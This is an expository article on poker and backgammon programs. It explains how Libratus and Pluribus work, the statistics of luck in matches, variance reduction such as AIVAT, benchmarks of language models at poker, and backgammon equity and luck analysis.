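A player who folded every hand to a bet would lose 750 mbb per hand, the average of the two forced bets. Hyperborean 2009 would lose more than half that much to the best possible opponent. But it lost less to Cepheus than any earlier program did, including the 2008 version of Polaris, which had narrowly beaten a team of professionals and was only about half as exploitable as Hyperborean.

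Hyperborean 2009 had this combination because of a technique called strategy grafting. Its designers solved a simplified version of the game in separate pieces, which let them represent more detail. The detail improved its ordinary play, but nothing guaranteed that the pieces fitted together, and an opponent who knew where to look could exploit the gaps. CFR-BR has nearly the opposite profile. It was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus. (The gap of 1.2 mbb between them is well within the margin of error, which was about 2.5 mbb for each.)

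An even match between two programs could therefore become very lopsided if one of them searched for the other's weaknesses instead of playing its fixed strategy.

### Libratus

Cepheus's method of working out the whole strategy in advance cannot work for no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version that researchers use has about 10^161 decision points. In January 2017, Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program, became the first program to beat top specialists at this version. Brown and Sandholm describe its three parts in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

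The first part of Libratus is a blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the game. A $100 bet differs little from a $101 bet, so the simplified game includes only certain bet sizes. It also groups similar hands in the last two betting rounds, sorting the 2.4 billion possible situations in the final round into 1.25 million groups. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a shorter account, that these simplifications cut the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12. For the simplified game, Libratus then ran a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through all of them.

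The blueprint is detailed for the early rounds but crude for the later ones, so the second part of Libratus works out a better strategy during play. When a hand reaches the third betting round, Libratus builds a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solves it. If the opponent then bets an amount missing from the model, Libratus adds that amount and solves the model again. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

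Chess programs also concentrate on the position in front of them, but this is harder in poker because the best way to play the rest of a hand depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and so on how the opponent played earlier. Many older programs assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint so far. An opponent could exploit this by playing differently, for instance by reaching the last round with more strong hands than the blueprint would produce.

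Libratus avoids the problem by adding a choice for the opponent to the model it solves. It uses the blueprint to estimate what each hand the opponent could hold is worth at this point. In the model, the opponent can either take that amount and stop, or play on against the new strategy. The opponent would profit by playing on with any hand the new strategy was weak against, so Libratus has to find a strategy that is good enough against every hand, including those the opponent was unlikely to hold at this point.

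Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on how exploitable this method can make a strategy. If no estimate of a hand's value is wrong by more than some amount, the exploitability of the whole strategy is at most twice that amount above the lowest exploitability anyone could reach by changing the strategy only in those parts of the game. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the blueprint's estimates are. Earlier methods guaranteed that the new strategy would never be more exploitable than the blueprint, but they played too cautiously in practice. Libratus could in principle end up slightly more exploitable than its blueprint.

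Tests on smaller poker games, where researchers could calculate exploitability exactly, suggest that the safeguard matters. The older, unsafe method cut exploitability from 91 to 5.5 mbb per hand in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. The safe method reduced it at least fourfold in all three games, to 23, 10 and 73 mbb. In another test, the opponent could make a bet missing from the program's model. Exploitability was 1,465 mbb when the program rounded the bet to the nearest known one, compared with 119 with safe nested solving.

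The third part, the self-improver, worked overnight during the match against humans. It identified the opening-round bet sizes that the opponents had used most and that were furthest from any size in the blueprint, then computed proper responses to some of them. The humans' attempts to find holes in the blueprint therefore helped determine which holes Libratus fixed. With minor exceptions, Libratus did not try to exploit the humans' mistakes, because that would have let them exploit it in turn.

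Libratus's matches against Baby Tartanian8, the same team's 2016 competition winner, were much closer than its matches against people. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by just 12 and 24 mbb per hand. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to it by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand (95% margin of error), so the two were about equal. Without its rarely used actions, the blueprint won by 18 ± 21, although Brown and Sandholm note that removing such actions also makes a program more predictable and thus more exploitable. With full nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28.

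Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four of the best heads-up specialists, who shared $200,000 partly according to how well they did. It won by 147 mbb per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each of them individually. If the hands are independent, the probability of a result this good by luck alone was about 0.0002. The whole project used about 25 million processor-core hours, of which the blueprint took about 6 million.

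DeepStack, which another team developed at the same time, re-solves the game in a similar way and uses a neural network to estimate what positions are worth. It beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm point out that its developers never showed it beating the best earlier programs.

### Pluribus and the loss of the guarantee

Pluribus (2019) plays no-limit hold'em with six players, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. The average strategy from CFR may not approach an equilibrium in this setting, and no known efficient algorithm finds one in general. Brown and Sandholm could still rely on a weaker result, that a CFR player does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the opponents it faced in training. But those opponents were all copies of Pluribus, so the result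 gives little assurance about how it would do against anyone else.

Pluribus nevertheless has a similar design to Libratus. Six copies of the program start by playing each other at random and gradually produce a blueprint, which Pluribus follows in the first betting round. The early rounds of training are close to worthless, so Pluribus gives later ones more weight, at least at first. After 1,000 training rounds of ordinary CFR, the first round still counts for one part in a thousand of the total, compared with about one part in 500,000 under Pluribus's weighting. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server, and Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computers would have cost about $144.

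After the first round, Pluribus searches for a better strategy as it plays, but looking ahead to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, would take too much computation. A chess program can stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of the position. In poker, the value of a position partway through a hand depends on how the opponents will respond to the strategy being considered. Brown and Sandholm give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a program that assumed its opponent would keep randomising evenly would calculate that always throwing rock does as well as any other strategy.

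Pluribus deals with this by assuming that each player, on reaching the point where the search stops, can choose among four ways of continuing. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy will do badly against at least one of them. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't give its cards away.

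Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments of 10,000 hands each and used AIVAT, a variance reduction method, to remove much of the luck from the results. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played against five humans at a time, drawn over 12 days from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error (the typical error in an estimated average) of 25. Brown and Sandholm calculated that a program with no edge would do at least this well about 3% of the time. This is good but not overwhelming evidence that Pluribus had an edge, since a range of two standard errors either side of the average just includes zero.

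In the second experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands, and their losses averaged 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20, so Ferguson's result by itself is weak evidence that he was a weaker player than Pluribus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Ferguson received the extra $2,000 promised to whichever of the two did better. The gap between them was 15 mbb per hand, with a standard error of about 30, so luck could easily have decided who got the money.

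The five copies of Pluribus in this experiment could not deliberately gang up on the human, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are.

### Six equal copies

If Pluribus plays in all six seats and the copies rotate seats, each has an expected value of zero by symmetry, as with two copies of a program. In the second experiment, a human as good as Pluribus would also have broken even on average against the five copies, so the losses of Elias and Ferguson measure how far they fell short of it.

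Every hand would still have a winner, apart from the occasional split pot, and after a long session the six copies would almost certainly have six different totals. Each copy would have a one-in-six chance of leading, and luck alone would determine which one did.

Identical copies of a program are not necessarily in equilibrium with each other. If two copies of Cepheus play each other, neither could gain more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand by switching to a different strategy. Nobody has proved a similar limit for six copies of Pluribus. One of them might gain a lot by changing its strategy, and two might gain by cooperating against the other four.

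Results would be harder to predict among six different programs that were equally good by some rating. As in three-player Kuhn poker, one program's choice of strategy could shift winnings between the others, so a program could lose on average without making any mistakes.

### Programs since Pluribus

Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, call CFR the dominant family of algorithms for large games with hidden information. Programs that solve the game as they play have only a few seconds for each decision, and the number of rounds of CFR they can run in that time affects how well they play. Li and Huang therefore work on running the rounds in parallel.

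GTO Wizard AI may be the strongest program with a published record against another leading program. It combines equilibrium-finding with neural networks trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play, and it computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it played 150,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GTO Wizard AI, report that it won by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. This is 194 mbb per hand, a bigger margin than Libratus had against the professionals.

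The company concludes that its program, GTO Wizard AI, is the strongest at no-limit hold'em. The match doesn't quite establish this, because the program has not played Libratus or Pluribus, and Brown and Sandholm decided against releasing Pluribus's code. Slumbot also works out its strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes, which Provost and colleagues say leaves it open to exploitation. They describe their own program's exploitability as close to zero, but as Hyperborean 2009 showed, winning matches is poor evidence of that. Johanson and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly for limit hold'em, but no one can yet do so for the full no-limit game.

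Programs that don't search during play have also improved. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (2026) describes MMPO, which trains a neural network for four days and can bet any fraction of the pot instead of choosing from a fixed list. Against Slumbot, it scored 28.2 mbb per hand more than Slumbot would have scored against itself with the same cards, about a seventh of GTO Wizard AI's margin over Slumbot. General-purpose language models have improved quickly too. GPT-4 lost 136 bb per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, about twice what a player who always folds would lose, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16.

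Commercial tools now cover other forms of poker. Pitt (2026) reports in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* that GTO Wizard's software can compute strategies for an entire two-player hand of pot-limit Omaha, in which each player has four private cards and can bet up to the size of the pot. The announcement is promotional, and solving the game would also require a limit on the strategies' exploitability, like the one for Cepheus. Heads-up limit hold'em still seems to be the largest form of poker played competitively that anyone has essentially solved.

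## How much luck decides a match between close poker programs

Baby Tartanian8 had an edge of 12 mbb per hand over its closest rival, but luck typically moves the result of a single hand by several thousand mbb. A program with an edge that small can easily lose a match.

### How many hands it takes

The standard deviation of a single hand is about 5 big blinds (bb) in limit hold'em and larger in no-limit, where either player can bet everything. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a program played a million hands of two-player no-limit against a copy of itself, with both sides starting every hand with 100 bb, and the standard deviation was about 13 bb. Bigger stacks and wilder opponents raise it. The published version of the paper (2018) gives results for 44,852 hands between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals, and the margin of error implies a standard deviation of about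 24 bb per hand.

Over a long match, good and bad luck partly cancel. If the hands are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the total after *n* hands has a standard deviation of σ√*n*, and the average per hand has one of σ/√*n*. Two equal programs will therefore produce an average within 1.96σ/√*n* of zero 95% of the time. An edge stands out from luck only if it is larger than that, which means that the number of hands needed is:

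*n* = (1.96 × σ / edge)²

Halving the edge quadruples the number of hands. The table uses 5 bb for limit and 13 bb for no-limit:

| Edge per hand | Hands needed, limit | Hands needed, no-limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mbb | 9,600 | 65,000 |
| 50 mbb | 38,000 | 260,000 |
| 10 mbb | 960,000 | 6.5 million |

A person who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need about 108 days to detect a 50 mbb edge at no-limit, and more than seven years to detect a 10 mbb edge.

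Published results agree with the formula. Bowling and colleagues report that a 100,000-hand match at limit hold'em has a 95% interval of 31 mbb either way, and 1.96 × 5 bb divided by √100,000 is 31 mbb. Cepheus beat only one of the older programs they tested, from 2003, by more than that. At no-limit, four professionals beat the program Claudico in 2015 by a little over 90 mbb per hand across 80,000 hands. Burch and colleagues call that result "only on the edge of statistical significance", and the formula gives a threshold for significance of 90 mbb.

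These numbers of hands are, if anything, too low. If a program's true edge is exactly 50 mbb, its measured edge will be below 50 about half the time, so a match of 38,000 hands of limit hold'em has only about a 50% chance of detecting the edge. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many hands.

### What happens between exact equals

When two copies of the same program play each other and swap seats, neither is the better player, however long the match, but one will still finish ahead. In limit hold'em, the standard deviation of each copy's total winnings is 500 bb after 10,000 hands and 5,000 bb after a million. Over the same period, the standard deviation of its average winnings per hand falls from about 50 mbb to about 5. A longer match therefore typically ends with a larger total lead but a smaller lead per hand.

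In limit hold'em, where totals move in steps of half a big blind, the chance that two equal programs tie exactly is about 1 in 2,500 after 10,000 hands and 1 in 25,000 after a million. If they don't tie, each has a 50% chance of winning, however long they play.

If one program is slightly better, the length of the match does matter. The following table gives the chance that the better program is ahead:

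| Hands played | Limit, 10 mbb edge | Limit, 50 mbb edge | No-limit, 10 mbb edge | No-limit, 50 mbb edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 84% | 53% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 99.9% | 60% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | over 99.9% | 78% | over 99.9% |

Even with an edge of 50 mbb per hand, a no-limit program loses about a third of its 10,000-hand matches.

### Playing the same cards twice

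The simplest form of variance reduction is the duplicate deal. The programs play a hand, then play it again with the same cards and the seats reversed. If one program got a king against a queen the first time, the other gets the king the second time, and most of the luck of the deal cancels.

Bowling and colleagues played a million such pairs between Cepheus and most of the older programs. By the formula, two million ordinary hands would have a margin of error of about 7 mbb per hand. Their margin was about 2.5, which would take roughly seven times as many ordinary hands to match.

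Two copies of a program that never randomised would tie every duplicate match exactly, because replaying each deal with the cards swapped would reverse the first result. Real poker programs do randomise, so a program may bluff in one hand of the pair and check in the other, and the same cards then lead to different results. Duplicate matches also require that players not remember the first hand. A human would remember it, so organisers need two people, each playing one side of the deal.

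### AIVAT, step by step

The action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT) goes further by estimating how lucky each hand was and subtracting that estimate from the result. Kuhn poker is small enough to show the whole calculation.

In the equilibrium where the first player always checks, that player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. When the first player has the king and the second has the jack, the first player wins 4/3 of a chip on average, so the luck of the deal is worth 4/3 − (−1/18) = 25/18 of a chip. Subtracting that luck gives an adjusted result of 2 − 25/18 = 11/18 if the second player bluffs and the first player wins two chips, or 1 − 25/18 = −7/18 if the second player doesn't bluff.

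Correcting every deal in this way cuts the standard deviation from 1.18 chips to 0.47, so measuring an edge takes about a sixth as many hands. The remaining variation comes from the players' own random choices. Compared with the average of 4/3, a bluff gains the first player 2/3 of a chip by luck and a check loses 1/3 of a chip. Correcting for that too gives 11/18 − 12/18 = −1/18 after a bluff and −7/18 + 6/18 = −1/18 after a check, so both hands now produce exactly the game value.

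Nobody knows the exact value of a position in full-size poker, so AIVAT uses estimates, which can be wrong. The corrections still average out to zero. Suppose a chance move has possible outcomes *a* with known probabilities *p*(*a*), and *u*(*a*) is any estimate of what each is worth. The correction after outcome *a* is:

*c*(*a*) = (the sum of *p*(*b*)*u*(*b*) over all outcomes *b*) − *u*(*a*)

The corrections average to zero for any *u*, because weighting each one by its probability and adding them up gives the average of *u* minus itself. Bad estimates remove less luck, but they cannot favour either player in the long run, and a player cannot gain by changing style to suit the method. This requires correct probabilities, which researchers know for a shuffled deck and for a program whose strategy they can inspect, but not for a human's choices.

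AIVAT also uses the fact that an opponent cannot see a program's cards. Burch and colleagues illustrate this with a hand of Leduc hold'em in which the first player has a queen, the second has a king, and the shared card is a jack. After a check, a raise and a call, the first player loses five chips. The second player would have acted the same if the first player had held the other jack, which would have made a pair and won. AIVAT therefore averages the result over every card the first player could have held, weighting each by how likely the first player's strategy was to play it this way.

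For a match in which researchers know one program's strategy, the full procedure is:

1. Replace the result of each hand with this average over all the cards the known program could have held.
2. For each deal of cards, add the correction *c*.
3. For each decision by the known program, add a correction in the same way, as if its random choice were a roll of the dice.
4. Average the adjusted results over all the hands.

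Burch and colleagues compared the methods on their million hands of no-limit self-play. The last column applies the formula to their standard deviations:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed to detect a 50 mbb edge |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 bb | 259,000 |
| Correcting for the cards only (an older method, MIVAT) | 10.6 bb | 174,000 |
| MIVAT, plus averaging over the known program's cards | 8.0 bb | 99,000 |
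| AIVAT | 4.0 bb | 25,000 |

The tenfold saving came from crude estimates, made with a small model of the game, that could not distinguish most card situations. With DeepStack's own estimates, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of its matches against professionals by 85%, which is equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands. DeepStack lost chips to three of the 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, but after adjustment for luck it was ahead of all 11, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Martin Sturc, one of the three, won 515 mbb per hand from DeepStack, but his adjusted result was a loss of 70 (with a margin of error of 119). In a separate series of 28 matches, each played until one side ran out of chips, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, but its chance of winning a match, estimated with AIVAT, was about 59%.

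### The luck that remains

AIVAT does not remove the luck in a player's choices when that player's strategy is unknown. If an opponent happens to bluff when the program has a strong hand, the program's score still includes the lucky gain. When researchers know nobody's strategy, AIVAT can remove only the luck of the cards, and it reduces to MIVAT.

The method also depends on researchers being honest, or at least disciplined, enough to fix their value estimates before they look at the data, because the proof that the corrections average zero assumes this. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took the 10,000 published hands that Pluribus played against professionals and chose the estimates after seeing the results. With one set of estimates, Pluribus and all 13 humans appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb per hand,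 which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other sets, the same hands appeared to show, with overwhelming statistical confidence, both that Pluribus was winning and that it was losing. Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. They also found a way to give less weight to hands with uncertain estimates, which reduces the number of hands needed by up to 43% but may introduce some bias.

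AIVAT adjusts the estimate of who played better but doesn't change how many chips each player won or lost. In one experiment, Pluribus finished with fewer chips than it started with, even though its luck-adjusted result was a win of 48 mbb per hand.

### Ranking the language models

General-purpose language models played each other at poker in several events in 2025 and 2026, and the press reported the winners much as it would for a chess tournament. In PokerBattle, which ran for about five days in October 2025, nine models played no-limit hold'em with blinds of $10 and $20. Each started with $100,000 and played 3,799 hands. Feedbagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists final bankrolls of $136,691 for OpenAI's o3, $133,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128,796 for Grok, while Meta's Llama 4 lost everything.

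With a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, a model's total after 3,799 hands has a standard deviation of about 800 bb, or $16,000. The gap between two models' totals has a standard deviation of about $23,000. o3 and Claude finished $3,050 apart, and two equally good models would finish at least that far apart about nine times in ten. If the gap did reflect skill, confirming it would take about 800,000 hands each.

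TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits o3's victory to its consistent play, which is hard to establish from so few hands. Its profit is 2.3 standard deviations above zero, but if all nine models were equally strong, the luckiest would do at least that well about one time in ten. Llama 4's loss is six standard deviations, which bad luck can't explain.

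These estimates assume ordinary stacks of around 100 big blinds. TechRadar describes the $100,000 as a bankroll, but tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament* describes it as each model's starting stack. If the models did start with $100,000, or 5,000 big blinds, the swings could have been much larger, and the order of the top finishers would be even weaker evidence of which model played better.

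Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) controlled for luck more carefully. Its 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, in games of 100 hands with a starting stack of 100 bb. Over 100 hands, luck alone gives results a standard deviation of about 130 bb, more than the starting stack. Vals AI found that the model that came first in one seating went out early in another. To compensate, it replayed the same shuffles with the models in different seats, a many-player version of duplicate deals, and used a rating system that tracks the uncertainty in each rating.

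GPT-5.2 came first, and GPT-5.1 had finished seven places below the older GPT-5. Each model played about 11,800 hands on average, which would leave a margin of error of around 235 mbb per hand without correction. The repeated shuffles should narrow that margin, but the seven-place gap could still be partly luck.

Google DeepMind's contest was much larger, if the reported figure of 900,000 hands is right. That figure comes from the title of an interview that the poker professional Liv Boeree did with someone from DeepMind, as relayed in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026). *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the two-player no-limit tournament for early February 2026 on Kaggle, a data science platform. The top eight models would play a knockout, and a full leaderboard would follow on February 4. The announcement came before the final,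 so it has no results.

If eight models shared 900,000 hands equally, each would have played 225,000, and its average would have a margin of error of about 54 mbb per hand without variance reduction. That is precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but probably not models ranked next to each other. The knockout is a weaker test because the champion needs to win only a few matches, and luck strongly affects each one.

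In the GTO Wizard Benchmark of March 2026, each model played only 5,000 hands, which would leave a margin of error of at least 360 mbb per hand without variance reduction. But the models played GTO Wizard AI, whose strategy the company knows, so it could apply AIVAT. The main results table in Provost and colleagues mixes standard errors with 95% margins, so the figures below come from their detailed results, in mbb per hand:

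| Player | Chips actually won | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −263 | −160 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +291 | −178 | 37 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −222 | −182 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +209 | −204 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −125 | −223 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −447 | −301 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −304 | −308 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | −857 | −600 | 77 |
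| A player who always folds | −631 | −646 | 17 |

GPT-5.4 won about 1,450 big blinds from GTO Wizard AI, a far stronger opponent. That is 290.5 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, which falls to 55.2 after averaging over all the cards GTO Wizard AI could have held. The cards GPT-5.4 received and the shared cards were worth another 95.9 mbb per hand, and GTO Wizard AI's random choices happened to help GPT-5.4 by 137.7. Subtracting both leaves a loss of 178.4 mbb per hand. Claude Opus 4.6 was lucky in the same ways. Judged by chips won, these two models would have ranked first and second, and both would have seemed better than GTO Wizard AI.

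Even after the adjustment, the order of the top five models is uncertain. The best and the fifth are 62 mbb apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 60. GPT-5.3 at its highest setting is clearly better than either Gemini model, by three to four standard errors. Near the bottom, Grok 4 is not distinguishable from a player who always folds.

If the true gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 at their highest settings is the 18 mbb in the table, each would need to play about 137,000 hands to tell them apart. Their 5,000-hand runs cost about $1,000 and $1,900, so runs of that length would cost around $80,000 in total.

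Newer models have since played the same opponent. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) report that GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 mbb per hand with an ordinary prompt and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170 ± 28. The margins they repeat for older models are standard errors. If the new ones are too, luck could easily explain GPT-5.5's improvement on GPT-5.3.

Li and colleagues also gave the models an aid without a poker solver. A program works out the situation (the type of hand, the betting so far, the size of the pot) and looks up advice that experienced players wrote for it. The model then picks from a short list of reasonable actions. GPT-5.5's loss fell to 57 ± 21 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 ± 44 to 80 ± 29, each an improvement of about 2.3 standard errors. Claude Opus 4.7's fell to 87 ± 64, an improvement that could be luck. The order of the three aided models is also uncertain, since GPT-5.5's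 lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is less than one standard error. GPT-5.5 with the aid is still 2.7 standard errors below breaking even, so GTO Wizard AI's lead over it is unlikely to be luck.

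## Backgammon: dice with everything in view

Backgammon involves chance, as poker does, but no hidden information. Both players see the whole board, and dice determine how far the pieces can move. Two equally strong programs have no reason to bluff, but every game still has a winner.

### The rules, and why nobody draws

These rules follow Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*. Each player has 15 checkers and moves them around a board of 24 narrow triangles, called points, in the opposite direction to the opponent. On each turn a player rolls two dice and moves one checker by each number, or the same checker by both. A double gives four moves instead of two, so a player who rolls 4-4 has four moves of four.

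A checker cannot land on a point that two or more opposing checkers occupy. If it lands on a single opposing checker, it hits that checker, which has to start again from the far end of the board. Once all of a player's checkers have reached the last quarter of the board, the player can start removing them, and whoever removes all 15 first wins.

A normal win is worth one point. If the loser has not removed any checkers, the win is a gammon, worth two points. If the loser also still has a checker in the winner's last quarter or waiting to re-enter the board, it is a backgammon, worth three.

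The doubling cube lets a player offer, before rolling, to double the value of the game. The opponent must either concede at the current value or accept and play on for twice as much, and only the player who accepted can make the next double. If we ignore gammons and later doubles, an opponent who accepts with a chance *p* of winning averages 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 points. Conceding loses one point, so accepting is better whenever *p* is above 25%.

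Backgammon has no rules for draws, unlike chess, where a game can be drawn by repetition, lack of material or stalemate. A backgammon game could have no winner only if it went on forever, with the players repeatedly hitting each other's checkers. In 1994 the mathematician Curt McMullen proved that the chance of this is zero, even if both players are trying to lose.

In *Backgammon Ends*, Zare explains the proof by imagining that every roll is 4-2. Each player's points are numbered by their distance from the end of that player's route. Both 4 and 2 are even, so a checker on an odd point stays on odd points. A hit checker restarts from 25, which is also odd, so the checkers on even points keep moving forward and no others replace them. One player's odd points are the other's even points, so a checker on an odd point can only hit one on an even point. Once the even points are empty, hitting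 stops and the game soon ends.

Zare calculates that up to 20 rolls to bring a player's hit checkers back onto the board, followed by about 9,000 rolls of 4-2 in a row, would be enough to end a game. The chance of such a sequence is at least 1 in 36^9020 from every position, and a game that continued forever would have to avoid it infinitely many times. Real games end far sooner, without such a sequence.

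### A best move in every position

The equity, or expected value, of a backgammon position is the average number of points a player would win from there if both sides played perfectly. The best move leads to the highest equity. It stays the best move even if the opponent knows about it in advance, because the opponent can see the board anyway and neither player knows the next roll. A perfect backgammon program could therefore publish its reply to every roll in every position without doing any worse, whereas a poker program that always bluffed with the same cards would soon lose money.

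For a small version of the game, such a program exists. In hypergammon each player has only three checkers, which gives 7,959,904 positions. Hugh Sconyers solved it in 1991, and Backgammon Galore, a reference site, describes how to do it:

1. List every position, with the true equity for finished games and zero for all the others.
2. For each unfinished position, go through the 21 different rolls and find the move that leads to the highest equity in the list.
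3. Average the 21 results, counting mixed rolls twice because they are twice as likely as doubles, and write the average into the list.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing, which takes about 150 passes.

The finished program only has to look up the best move. Full backgammon has about 18.5 quintillion positions, more than two trillion times as many, so nobody has solved it, and programs rely on estimates.

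Some positions may have no equity. When players compete for money instead of in a match, nothing limits how often they can double, so the stakes in a volatile position can grow faster than the chance of reaching them shrinks, and the average result then never settles on a number. In *Are there undefined equities in backgammon?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Chow concludes that such positions very likely exist, but acknowledges that the argument falls slightly short of a proof. Zare notes that the problem disappears in matches to a fixed number of points, or with a limit on the cube.

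### Measuring the luck of a roll

Because every position has an equity, a program can measure how lucky each roll was. The luck of a roll is the player's equity after it, assuming the best move, minus the equity before it, which is the average over all 36 possible rolls. If the player then makes a worse move, the equity lost is an error.

Near the end of a game played without the doubling cube, White has two checkers left, five and three points from the end of the board, and has just rolled 2-1. Black has three checkers left, each one point from the end of the board, and will need two more turns unless Black's next roll is a double, which would remove all three at once.

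White's best move is to use the whole roll to remove the nearer checker. That leaves one checker five points away, and 31 of the 36 possible rolls would remove it next turn. White wins if Black fails to roll a double and White then rolls one of those 31, a chance of 30/36 × 31/36, or about 72%. Winning a point 72% of the time and losing one 28% of the time gives an equity of +0.435.

Suppose White instead moves both checkers forward, leaving them four points and one point away. Only 29 rolls now remove both, so White's equity falls to +0.343. Black rolls 6-5 and removes two checkers, leaving one. White then rolls 3-2, which does not remove both checkers, and Black wins.

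| Event | White's equity afterwards | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rolls 2-1 | +0.435 | | Starting point |
| White moves both checkers | +0.343 | −0.093 | White's error |
| Black rolls 6-5 | +0.611 | +0.269 | Luck |
| White rolls 3-2 | −1 | −1.611 | Luck |

By this method, the error reduced White's average result, calculated before the roll, by only 0.093 points. White could still reasonably complain that it lost the game, because a roll of 3-2 would have removed a single checker from five points away.

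The luck of a roll averages zero. On White's last turn, each of the 29 winning rolls would have gained 0.389 points and each of the seven losing rolls would have lost 1.611, so the total gains and losses cancel exactly. White's luck over the whole example totals −1.343. Subtracting that from the result of −1 gives a luck-adjusted result of +0.343, which is what White's position was worth after the error.

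AIVAT makes the same correction for the cards in poker, but backgammon needs no further steps because no player has hidden cards or makes random choices. GNU Backgammon, the leading free program, labels a roll lucky or unlucky if it moves the equity by more than 0.3 points, and very lucky or unlucky above 0.6, according to the *Luck analysis* page of its manual. White's 3-2 would count as very unlucky, while Black's 6-5 would get no label. The software also rates a player's luck over a whole match, with joke ratings from "Haaa-haaa" to "Cheater".

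Before the first roll, the two sides are in the same situation, so each has an equity of zero. Two perfect players would therefore have the same chance of winning. If neither side makes an error, the final result is the sum of the luck, so the player with the luckier rolls always wins.

Between unequal players, "luckier" can mean two things. In a 2022 post to the GNU Backgammon mailing list, Chow distinguishes the total luck over all rolls, which skill cannot affect, from the number of games in which a player was the luckier one. A player could be the unluckier one in 90% of games, by 0.1 points each, and the luckier one in the other 10%, by 0.9 points each, for a total luck of zero.

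Chow illustrates this with a ball that drifts left and right at random on a football pitch until it crosses a goal line. The ball starts in the middle if the players are equally strong, and nearer the goal the better player is attacking if they are not. The better player then wins more often, although each step is equally likely to go either way. In backgammon, the better player needs less luck to win, gets that small amount in most games, and occasionally suffers a long run of bad rolls. A weaker player may correctly notice that the opponent was luckier in most games and wrongly expect this to even out.

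### How the programs learned, and how people mark them

In July 1979 a program beat the world backgammon champion in a match to seven points. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) describes this as the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in a recognised intellectual activity. A single short match is weak evidence of who was stronger.

The programs that followed descend from TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed in the 1990s. The Chess Programming Wiki lists his papers about it from 1994 to 2002. TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate each side's chances in a position, and it learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted towards the actual result. The dice helped by taking the program into a wide variety of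 positions even when it kept choosing the move it rated best.

Jellyfish (1995), Snowie (1998), GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon (XG, 2009) all use neural networks too. According to Chow, current programs also learn without human judgements, although they receive some calculated features as well as the raw board. They still train without the doubling cube, and separate formulas handle doubling decisions.

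A program can check its initial evaluation with a rollout, which means playing the same position many times and averaging the results. In *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, Chow used XG to check a book whose advice came from Jellyfish. In one position, Jellyfish's choice averaged −0.194 points over 5,184 games and XG's averaged −0.070, each with a margin of error of 0.007. Without variance reduction, the margin for the same number of games would have been about 0.05, even with the cube out of play.

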